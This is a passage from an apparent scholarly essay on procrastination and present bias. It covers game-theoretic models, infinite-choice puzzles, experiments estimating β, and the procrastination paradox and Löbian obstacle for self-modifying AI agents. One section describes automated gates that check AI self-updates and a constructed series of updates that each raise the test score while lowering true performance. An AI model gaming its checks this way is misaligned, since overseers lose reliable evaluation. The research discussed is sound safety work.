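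In the post's mathematical version, all the selves value the same stream of rewards and discount it exponentially, so there is no present bias. Each self makes the best choice it can, given correct beliefs about what its successors will do, yet together they do badly. In an illustration with the same structure, each day's self chooses a reward of 0, 1 or 2, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Every self chooses 1 as long as all earlier selves did. If any self chooses something else, all later selves choose 0 forever. Choosing 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to today's self, while choosing 2 is worth only 2 because all later rewards would be 0. The agent therefore keeps choosing 1, although choosing 2 every day would be worth 20.

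The threat is weak because, if a self did choose 2, its successor would have no good reason to choose 0. Choosing 2 again would better serve the goal they share. Requiring every self to do its best after any history, including one in which the pattern was broken, removes the trap. Let w be the least that the agent can then get from any day onwards. A self can always choose 2 and leave its successors to provide at least w, so w must be at least 2 + 0.9w. Therefore w is at least 20, which is the most the agent could ever get.

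The post acknowledges that the threat may not be credible, but argues that the standard test for credibility is too strict. People do punish others when it no longer serves any purpose, and someone who deeply distrusted themselves might carry out such threats against themselves. This is possible, but the trap then depends on selves who act against their own goal. Present-biased selves can get stuck without a threat. In the repeated choice between 16 and 30, a self that expects its successors to be impatient whatever it does takes the 16 because it prefers it.

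The author suggests that people escape because a shared identity can take the place of this prediction. A recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because being sober is part of who they are, without calculating how a lapse would affect their later choices. The author presents this as a conjecture and has not yet proved it.

### How much people rely on outside supports

Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, think that philosophers and psychologists focus too much on what happens inside the head when they study willpower. They compare self-control to arithmetic. Few people can multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, because they can't remember all the intermediate results, but almost anyone can do it with pencil and paper. Similarly, they argue, a self-controlled person is often someone who has arranged their life so that they rarely need much willpower.

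They note that only 15–20% of adults describe themselves as chronic procrastinators or say that procrastination interferes with their main goals, fewer than one might expect from experiments on discounting. They take this as a sign that people's surroundings do much to keep them from procrastinating. The figure fits that view, but it would also fit if most people had a mild present bias or good personal rules.

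It is also not always clear where the support ends and the resolution begins. Some households keep rent money and fun money in separate envelopes. The envelopes make it obvious when someone breaks the rule, but as Bénabou and Tirole point out, nothing stops a single person from taking money out of the wrong one. An external record can strengthen a personal rule by making lapses harder to forget. In the two-day work example, a weak-willed person gives up on the first day if they are unlikely to remember it, but perseveres if a written record will remind them.

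External control that leaves no room for choice can prevent a person from gaining the confidence to persevere later. Suppose a person begins with a 40% belief that they are strong-willed, and someone else forces them to persevere on the first day. They learn nothing about themselves, so their belief is still 40% the next day and they don't start work. If they had been free to give up and had persevered anyway, they might have gained enough confidence to try again. This prediction of Bénabou and Tirole's model is a reason to prefer supports that record behaviour to those that compel it.

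### Which delays a resolution could end

A resolution does not help an agent that has a good reason to wait, such as the chance of an easier day. It also does not remove the unpleasantness of resisting temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, though a person who refuses to reconsider may feel the temptation less.

A sophisticated agent can gain a great deal if it can trust its own resolutions. In one of the projects that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, the agent never starts because it foresees that it would put off the second stage. To its middle self, finishing promptly would feel like a cost of 6 and waiting like a cost of 5. A resolution that outweighed this difference of 1 would let the agent complete the project and get the reward of 10. But the agent still won't start if it expects to break the resolution.

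The naive agent has the opposite problem. It believes all its resolutions, so none of them makes a difference. With the task that costs 100 and yields 20 a day, it resolves each morning to act the next day, which it already expected to do, and each new resolution seems as reliable as the last. In Ainslie's terms, it always believes it can be impatient now and patient later, so it sees nothing to lose by lapsing.

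The agent values acting tomorrow at 1,489 and acting today at 1,484, so it would act at once if it thought there was more than about a 1 in 300 chance that waiting today meant never doing the task. Even without that doubt, it could act if it resolved to do the task on a particular day and then refused to reconsider, as Holton recommends, whereas Akerlof moved the date every morning.

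## The view that self-trust alone can cause endless delay

An agent with no present bias can also put something off forever. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine, which never stops improving, and asked when its owner should drink it (Futility Closet, *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Suppose, for example, that the wine is worth 1 − 1/n if opened on day n and 0 if never opened. It is then worth 0 on day 1, 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100.

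The owner gives every date the same weight and always ranks the outcomes the same way. On day n, waiting one more day raises the wine's value by 1/n − 1/(n+1), which is always positive. Yet an owner who waits every day gets nothing, which is no better than opening the bottle on day 1 and worse than opening it on any other day.

Foresight limits delay for an agent with present bias, but not here. Suppose the self on day 10 plans to open the bottle. This makes sense only if it expects every later self to wait, because otherwise it would do better to leave the bottle for one of them to open. But if every self after day 11 will wait, the self on day 11 would open the bottle rather than get nothing, so the self on day 10 is wrong to expect it to wait. The selves can't all plan to wait either, because the self on day 10 would then open the bottle at once. No set of plans lets every self do what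 is best while correctly predicting the others.

The owner might instead have a vaguer form of self-trust, believing that whatever tomorrow's self does will be at least as good as opening the bottle tomorrow. This belief implies every day that waiting is better, so the owner never drinks the wine, and the belief is false every day.

### Good choices without end

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) discusses several puzzles of this kind. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so the man accepts. Every evening after that, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts each time. He therefore spends eternity in Hell with an ever-growing credit of days in Heaven.

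They argue that the man's mistake is to judge each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. An offer that is good by itself can be worthless as part of a series. But they also describe a case in which someone takes this into account and still ends up badly off.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the first. If she takes finitely many others, she gets a little more apple and stays. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

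If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she should ignore this argument. With finitely many combinations, one is best, and it must include every piece that improves any combination it is added to. With infinitely many, there may be no best combination, and the argument fails. Eve should take some large finite number of pieces, although she could always have picked a larger number.

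If she decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on how her present choice affects her later ones. If she could bind herself irrevocably, she could take a million pieces and then stop. If she thought that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, she should refuse it. But Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is certain her present choice won't affect her later ones, she ought to take every piece. A provisional plan to stop at a million wouldn't help, because when she reached the next piece she would still be better off taking it.

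To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve as the decision-maker with an infinite line of advisers, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The other advisers should do the same for their pieces, and their combined advice gets her expelled. In their view, rational people in this position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Eve would need to be bound, as Odysseus was with ropes, even though her preferences, unlike his, never change.

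Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, which relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should give it up. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares people in Eve's position to those with intransitive preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Both are vulnerable to a series of trades that are individually attractive but together leave them worse off. Unlike intransitive preferences, however, Eve's have no obvious defect.

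The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", whose preferences form a loop. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can earn $10,000 by moving up one setting, a change he can't feel, but he can never move back down permanently. He prefers each setting to the one before, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000, where he would be in agony. One can blame his trouble on that loop. The wine's owner has no such loop, because the wine is better each day than the day before, and on every day but the first it is better than no wine.

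One response is to judge whole strategies instead of single acts. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone with infinite time who can always produce more good by waiting, and suggests that morality must then apply to strategies. Never producing any good is clearly a bad strategy. This explains what is wrong with always waiting, but a self who has adopted a better strategy can still ask why it should follow that strategy today. McClennen and Hedden disagree about the answer.

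In all these cases the chooser gains something by going on, but indifference about timing can also be enough for endless delay. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent and might say "0" every time. They think he would be irrational only if he could have formed an intention that made him more likely to say "1" and did not.

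### A button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply this to an artificial agent that can rewrite itself. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Their agent wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

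1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step I will either press it or have found an argument that it will be pressed later anyway.
3. If I press it, I get what I want. If I have found such an argument, I also get what I want, because my arguments are sound.
4. It is therefore fine not to press the button now.

The agent does nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who are always planning to do something later. Yudkowsky had already used a formal version of the argument in *The Procrastination Paradox*, against one proposal for letting agents trust their successors.

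A naive agent with present bias puts off acting forever because it wrongly predicts what its later selves will want. A self-trusting agent correctly predicts what its successor will want and how it will reason, but it makes the mistake of accepting the successor's conclusion that the button will be pressed. The successor reached that conclusion by trusting its own successor, and so on, and no agent in the chain ever presses the button.

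### An agent that acts on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares make the argument precise using formal theories, whose axioms and rules of inference are exact enough for a computer to check any proof. Examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A theory can be consistent but unsound, because false statements don't always contradict each other.

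Their agent has a fallback action. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust can suggest a different action, along with a proof that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. The design resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that doing so is useful.

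Suppose the suggestion is to create a successor with the same design, whose fallback is at least as good as the agent's own. The successor will either use that fallback or do something that it has proved to be at least as good. If whatever it proves is true, creating it is safe. The agent therefore needs to be able to prove, for every statement φ,

□φ → φ

where □φ means "my successor's theory proves φ". This is a schema, or template for axioms, and it expresses complete trust in the successor's reasoning.

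Suppose pressing the button is the fallback, worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the successor achieves. The agent knows that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. By the schema, the agent infers that the conclusion of any such proof is true. It has therefore proved that waiting today is worth at least 1, so it waits. Since every successor does the same, waiting is worth 0, and the agent has proved something false.

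Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the problem is not specific to buttons. If φ is the statement "0 = 1", the schema becomes "if my successor's theory proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this means that the successor's theory is consistent. If the agent and its successor use the same theory, that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory of the relevant kind can do this, so the agent's theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that any action is as good as any other.

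Martin Löb's theorem is more precise. If a theory proves "if I prove φ, then φ is true", it already proves φ. A theory can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it proves the statement anyway. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof. It uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if the theory proves ψ, then φ". In outline:

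1. Assume the theory proves □φ → φ.
2. If the theory proves ψ, it also proves what ψ is equivalent to, namely □ψ → φ. It can also check its proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ. Putting these together, it proves φ.
3. The theory can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. With the assumption in step 1, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. The theory has now proved ψ.
5. It can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and with step 4 it proves φ.

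This argument holds whether or not φ is true. If φ is "waiting is at least as good as pressing the button", an agent that trusts its own proofs of φ will prove φ. Fallenstein and Soares observe that such an agent could also prove that its successor's fallback is the worst possible policy.

The obvious alternative is to use ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, without the schema. The agent then can't show that a successor using ZFC is safe, so it can't approve the rewrite, even if the change is harmless. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle is useful in the case of the button, because the agent can't justify waiting and so uses its fallback, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

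An agent could try to avoid the paradox by waiting only when it can prove that waiting is strictly better. This rule blocks the argument about the button, because no outcome is worth more than 1, but it doesn't help the owner of the wine, for whom each day's wait seems strictly better. It also causes trouble for a Gödel machine whose fallback is to carry on unchanged. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one. It therefore can't prove that anything is strictly better than carrying on.

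### Chains of theories

Since an agent can't fully trust a successor that uses the same theory, it might create one that uses a different theory. In the simplest version, T₀ is ZFC, T₁ is T₀ plus the schema of trust in T₀, T₂ is T₁ plus the schema of trust in T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

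If waiting also moves the agent down one theory, this chain works like a deadline. The agent might put off pressing the button seven times, but then it runs out of theories and presses the button. But the limit is a serious drawback for an agent meant to keep improving. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the limit, and each version can prove less than the one before.

A chain of theories with no last member would remove the limit, because each theory would trust the next and the agent could rewrite itself forever. Defining such a chain is awkward, because each theory's definition refers to the next, so no theory can be defined first. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. The proof doesn't guarantee that the theories are consistent. Yudkowsky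 and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of consistent theories, but those theories are unsound.

Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains why this happened. If each theory in an infinite sequence of extensions of PA proves the soundness of the next, then all the theories in the sequence have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a nonstandard model also contains extra "numbers" larger than all of these. A theory with only nonstandard models proves something that is false of the ordinary numbers.

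Suppose each agent in the sequence presses the button unless its theory proves that a later agent will. Each theory can prove that the next agent will either press the button or have a sound proof that someone later will. Every theory therefore proves that a later agent will press the button, so no agent does. The claim that someone presses it is true only in models where this happens at an infinitely large step number, after all the ordinary steps.

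The proof assumes that the sequence can be defined in the language of arithmetic. This condition doesn't exempt artificial agents, because any sequence that a program can compute is definable in that language. Mathematicians are still studying how much such conditions matter. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) examines when each theory in a sequence can prove the "n-consistency" of the next, a stronger form of consistency. The answer depends on n, how complex the definition of the sequence may be, and even how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic.

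A more useful remedy is to trust the successor only about some statements. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA plus one axiom:

if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can check whether n encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. But PA can't prove for all n at once that n encodes no such proof, because that would mean proving that ZFC is consistent. If it could, a version of Löb's argument would make T₀ inconsistent.

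Fallenstein's proof that the theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest n would then encode a contradiction, and the extra axiom of Tₙ would add nothing to PA. The theory before it would be PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀ in finitely many steps. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are all the theories after it.

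Unlike the earlier sequence, this one is also sound, but each theory proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough to trust the successor about Π₁ statements, which have the form "for every number x, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. If a Π₁ statement is false, it has a counterexample that PA can check, so a theory that extends PA and proves the statement contradicts itself. A consistent theory that extends PA therefore never proves a false Π₁ statement.

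"The world is not destroyed at any time t" has this form if a computer can work out what happens up to each t. An agent with this goal can approve rewrites indefinitely. Each rewrite uses a theory with a higher index, so the agent never runs out of theories, and Fallenstein shows that the theories eventually stop getting weaker by a standard measure of strength.

"Someone presses the button at some time" doesn't have this form, because no number of steps without a press would refute it. The agent can't rely on its successor's proof of that statement, so the chain gives it no reason to wait. The chain also can't help an agent delegate a goal that may take any length of time to achieve. Trust is easier to justify for avoiding a disaster than for getting something done at some unspecified time.

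### What a deadline or discounting changes

The paradox depends on the agent having no reason to press the button sooner. Suppose instead that pressing it t periods late is worth δ^t, where δ is less than 1. Pressing now is then worth 1, and waiting is worth at most δ. If δ is 0.99, even an agent that trusts its successor completely can conclude only that waiting is worth 0.99. Since waiting is worse than pressing now, an agent with a sound theory can't prove that the two are equally good.

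This removes the temptation to wait but not the logical problem with full self-trust. If an agent's theory proves its own consistency, the theory is still inconsistent, so it can also prove that waiting is worth 1, or 1,000. The agent might never find such a proof, but its design doesn't guarantee that it won't.

Discounting can, however, make restricted trust sufficient in more cases. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each period and discounts later rewards so that their total weight is finite. With δ = 0.9, for example, the total weight is 10, and everything after the first fifty periods weighs only about 0.05. If one plan is worse than another, then by some finite date it will have fallen too far behind to catch up, even with the highest possible rewards from then on. "This plan is at least as good as the fallback" is therefore a Π₁ statement,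 provided a computer can calculate the rewards and weights. The agent can trust its successor's proof of it and keep rewriting itself.

Discounting prevents endless delay in some cases but not all. In the first illustration, an owner with δ = 0.99 would open the wine on day 10 or day 11, which they would value equally. But if the wine's value grew by 2% a day without limit, each day's wait would multiply its present value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so waiting would always look better. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by capping the rewards.

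A deadline prevents endless delay because the last agent has to press the button. The agent before it can therefore trust it and safely wait, and so can all the earlier ones. They may leave the button until the last moment, which does no harm if they don't care when it is pressed. The owner of the wine would likewise do best to open it on the last possible day. But a deadline doesn't work if each self can move it, as Akerlof's parcel shows.

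Risk discourages delay much as discounting does. If there is a 1% chance each day that the button will break, waiting gives at most a 99% chance of success, so the agent should press now. It should also press now if it thinks there is any chance that none of its successors will press. An agent that is completely indifferent about timing and completely certain that a successor will press is therefore unusual.

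A comment on the online post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that it seems unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite decision problems, since many methods of reasoning fail on them and such situations seem very unlikely. This is a fair reason not to expect real agents to wait forever beside a button, but it does not remove the Löbian obstacle. An agent meets that obstacle the first time it tries to justify a successor that uses the same theory, whether or not more rewrites follow.

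### Agents that don't rely on proofs

People don't act on formal proofs, and an artificial agent couldn't prove much about the physical world. Fallenstein and Soares accept that their assumption is unrealistic, but they give two reasons for making it. A program's source code is a mathematical object, so an agent that wanted to be very confident about its successor's code would probably use some form of logic. They also expect similar problems to arise for agents that don't use proofs.

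Their evidence for the second claim is a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed in 2013, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements to get around the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein later showed that the procrastination paradox recurs in this system in almost the same form. So replacing proof with probability is not enough by itself, though the failure of one such system doesn't show that all of them will fail.

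Ahrenbach argues that Löb's theorem is also a problem for the logics that philosophers and economists use to describe knowledge and belief. The box in the proof can mean "the agent knows" instead of "the theory proves". The proof still works if the agent can draw simple inferences, knows what it knows and can consider sentences that refer to themselves. The most widely used logic of knowledge also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. Logics of belief have a similar problem if they assume that agents never believe contradictions.

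One could object that these logics don't allow self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can think about such sentences, and that game theorists already define common knowledge self-referentially, as something like "φ is true, and everybody knows this sentence". He proposes two "Löb-safe" logics that relax the standard axioms. The obstacle therefore isn't confined to mathematics, but his argument still concerns agents that fully accept or reject a statement, so an agent with degrees of belief may avoid the obstacle.

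In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up that possibility, starting from Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

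They study updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. In one version, the agent picks a complete policy covering every situation. If a policy's results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for any policy that involves self-modification, an equally good one produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

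This agent would also press the button, because any policy that includes a press is better than one that doesn't. It would still fail in the wine case, where no policy is best. And we learn little about trust from this result, because the agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation. Demski and colleagues point out that a powerful agent couldn't realistically plan every action at once. A good theory should explain how it can trust a later self whose choices it can't yet predict.

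In the other version, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, and its selves may fail to coordinate. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to choose red, it will choose red too, although both selves would prefer two greens.

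Demski and colleagues prove that this version also tiles under several conditions. The agent must know that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, and each self-modification may change only one response. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could identify now. They compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that the assumption is strong, and it is close to assuming self-trust in order to prove it. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

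Their theorems are about whether an agent wants to change its later selves, not whether it ever acts. If an agent chose each response separately and was sure that a later self would press the button, it would be indifferent between pressing and waiting, so it could trust its later selves in the theorems' sense and still never press the button.

Today, systems that propose changes to themselves usually rely on tests or an automated reviewer to decide which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such check can always reach a decision and also accept every improvement and nothing else. For any check that always reaches a decision, one can write a program that works out whether the check will accept it, then performs badly if so and well if not. Making the check partly random doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds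 of the time in every case.

A gate that accepts nothing avoids every bad update but also postpones every improvement forever, rather like an agent stopped by the Löbian obstacle. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a gate would fail on updates that nobody designed to defeat it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate that judges single updates, the result is close to a classic theorem about what programs can decide about other programs.

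They also show that the guarantees return if the gate tests a limited number of proposals, each for a limited time. It can then run every test and pick an update that improves the test score, if there is one. But the test score may not reflect what matters in the long run. They construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. For example, suppose each test lasts 100 steps and a system must make an expensive repair at step 90. An update that moves the repair to step 101 would improve the system's test score, even if the delay made the repair more expensive.

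## Evidence on whether people's preferences reverse and whether they foresee it

According to the theory of naive delay, people's preferences shift towards the present as a date approaches, and people don't expect this shift. Economists have tested both claims and dispute the results. To test the first, they need to know how the same person ranks the options at two different times. To test the second, they also need the person's prediction of their later ranking, or a choice that depends on that prediction.

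### Why choices about money are weak evidence

Most early experiments offered people sums of money on different dates. An experimenter might ask what sum today would be as good as $50 in a month, and then what sum in a month would be as good as $50 in two months. If the first answer is lower, the person seems to have a present bias. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) cites two such studies in which almost half of the participants gave inconsistent answers. Of these inconsistencies, 60% in one study and 80% in the other pointed towards present bias.

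But someone who receives money today doesn't have to spend it today. Suppose they can have $100 now or $110 in a month, and can borrow at 2% a month. If they choose the $110, they can borrow $107 now, repay about $109 from the later payment, and have more to spend today than the $100 would give them. Even someone with a strong present bias should therefore choose the later sum. The experimenter can learn about the interest rate they face from this choice, but very little about β.

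People may also take money today because they doubt that the experimenter will pay them later. In experiments by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, people preferred a certain early payment to a later one that had an 80% chance of arriving. When both chances were halved, to 50% and 40%, people were more patient. People seem to value certainty for its own sake, and an immediate payment is usually the only certain one. Augenblick and colleagues report that inconsistency almost disappeared, on average, in three studies that carefully controlled the reliability of payments and the trouble of collecting them.

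In Augenblick and colleagues' own test of choices about money, 75 students divided $20 between two dates, with same-day payments made in cash on the spot. The students put about 50 cents more on the earlier date when it was the day they made the choice. The researchers estimated β at 0.974. When they used only the choices with three-week delays, they estimated it at 0.988, which they couldn't distinguish from 1.

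Choices about money can still be informative in some groups. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, studied 697 low-income high-school students in China. The students allocated 7% more money and 4.2% more food to the earlier date when they chose on that date than when they chose in advance. Their choices about money predicted their weight, smoking, drinking and school results better than their choices about food did. Teenagers with little money may be unable to borrow and may spend payments quickly, which would make their choices about money more informative. Cheung and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the better-off participants in other studies had few self-control problems to begin with.

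### Changing one's mind about unpleasant work

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by using work instead of money, because people can't save or borrow units of an experimental task. In 2012 Augenblick and colleagues gave Berkeley students two dull jobs, transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and completing rows in a game of Tetris. One unit of either job took a little under a minute.

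In the first week, the students divided the work between the second and third weeks. They did this at five exchange rates, so that each task in the second week replaced between half a task and one and a half tasks in the third. In the second week, they divided the same work again, but now part of it was due that day. A computer then picked one of their decisions at random, and they had to carry it out. Everyone who completed the seven-week experiment received $100 at the end, regardless of when they had chosen to work.

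Of the 102 students who began, 80 finished and gave answers usable for the main estimates. They assigned about 9% more tasks to the earlier date when choosing in advance than when choosing on that date.

The researchers estimated β by comparing such a shift with the students' response to changes in the exchange rate. In their model, making the earlier work immediate has the same effect on how students divide tasks between the two weeks as multiplying the exchange rate by β. If β is 0.9, for example, students postpone as much work as they would if each task done now replaced 10% fewer tasks next week.

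This is direct evidence of a reversal, because the same students changed their minds about the same two dates. Exponential discounting can't explain it, but temptation could, and so could an unexpectedly busy week. However, the students whose choices about work showed present bias were also the ones who wanted to give their earlier decisions more weight, while people who had merely had bad luck would have more reason to stay flexible. The results may not apply to everyone, since students willing to wait seven weeks for $100 may be unusually patient.

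Augenblick and Rabin (2019) also found present bias in effort in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for immediate work than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. This favours the β–δ model over hyperbolic discounting, which predicts that choices would also differ between near and distant future dates.

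These designs may understate present bias because each decision is unlikely to take effect. In the Berkeley experiment, a choice made on the day of the work had a 9% chance of being the one the student had to carry out. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. The consequences of procrastinating are usually certain, so procrastinators' present bias may be stronger than most experiments indicate. The result also suggests that a model that only gives extra weight to the present omits the effect of certainty.

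### What the pooled estimates show

Because results vary so much between experiments, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all based on experiments in which people divided a budget between two dates. On average, people were present-biased, but the estimates differed widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money.

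They also found signs of modest selective reporting, in which researchers are more likely to publish results that show present bias. Correcting for it weakened the difference between money and other rewards, which leaves some doubt about whether people treat the two so differently.

A later and larger analysis also found less present bias for money than for other rewards. In *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, they found no sign of selective reporting and estimated β at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Both intervals are below 1, and they don't overlap.

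This difference in β greatly affects delay. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a naive and very patient agent with a β of 0.938 never does a task whose benefits take more than about fifteen days to match its cost. With a β of 0.750, the limit is three days.

The pooled figures support the claim that preferences shift towards the present, but they are averages, so some people may have no present bias. The category of other rewards combines things as different as food and work, so its figure of 0.750 is a poor guide to any particular task.

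### Why the date of a task reveals so little

Outside the laboratory, researchers often observe only the date on which people file their taxes, choose a health plan or finish a piece of work. A rush at the deadline could result from present bias or from people waiting for an easier day.

For example, suppose someone must do a task today or tomorrow, for a later reward that is the same either way. Each day's cost is equally likely to be any whole number from 11 to 20, so tomorrow's expected cost is 15.5. With a β of 0.75, the person treats that as about 11.6 and acts today only if today's cost is 11, which has a 10% chance. Now suppose someone has no present bias, and each day's cost is 5 with a 10% chance and 20 otherwise. Tomorrow's expected cost is 18.5, so this person acts today only if today's cost is 5. In both cases, 90% of people wait until tomorrow.

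Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that this problem is general. They imagine an observer who knows the exact probability that a person will finish on each day, but not the costs and benefits, which are drawn from the same distribution each day. As long as the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, the observer can find a distribution that fits those probabilities for any β and δ, including β = 1. This holds whether the person is fully sophisticated or fully naive.

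Researchers can estimate β by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias (β = 1) and the payoffs are uniformly distributed. An observer who knows δ and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but assumes one of several other common distributions, would estimate β at between 0.561 and 0.819, depending on the distribution. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that researchers would be unlikely to detect the mistake in real data.

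The observer could learn more by asking the person each day how much they would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. As the deadline approaches, the value of waiting falls quickly for someone who is waiting for an easy day, because they have fewer chances left, and more slowly for someone with a present bias. In another calculation, Heidhues and Strack find that the observer learns almost nothing from five days of such answers but can estimate β closely from twenty if δ is known. Last-minute filing alone doesn't support present bias over waiting for a good reason. The effort experiments avoid this difficulty because they record the change of mind directly.

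*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; final draft made public in 2025) shows that any β and δ can fit even a long record of repeated choices, such as grocery purchases, if the observer knows nothing about what people enjoy. To narrow down β and δ, the observer needs circumstances that change the future value of a choice without changing its immediate value. For instance, an expected price rise is a reason to buy extra margarine today but doesn't make today's margarine taste better. With two such circumstances, only a finite number of pairs of β and δ fit the data.

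In practice it is still hard to tell those pairs of β and δ apart. Researchers can estimate the product βδ fairly precisely, but the two parameters have similar effects on choices. For example, an agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 and an agent with β = 0.99 and δ = 0.8 both give the next period a weight of 0.792. They differ over later periods: the first gives a benefit ten periods away a weight of about 0.72, and the second about 0.11. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking directly for reversals, or for people's willingness to restrict their later choices. Their method also assumes that people foresee their present bias perfectly, so it can't test whether they do.

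### What people predict about themselves

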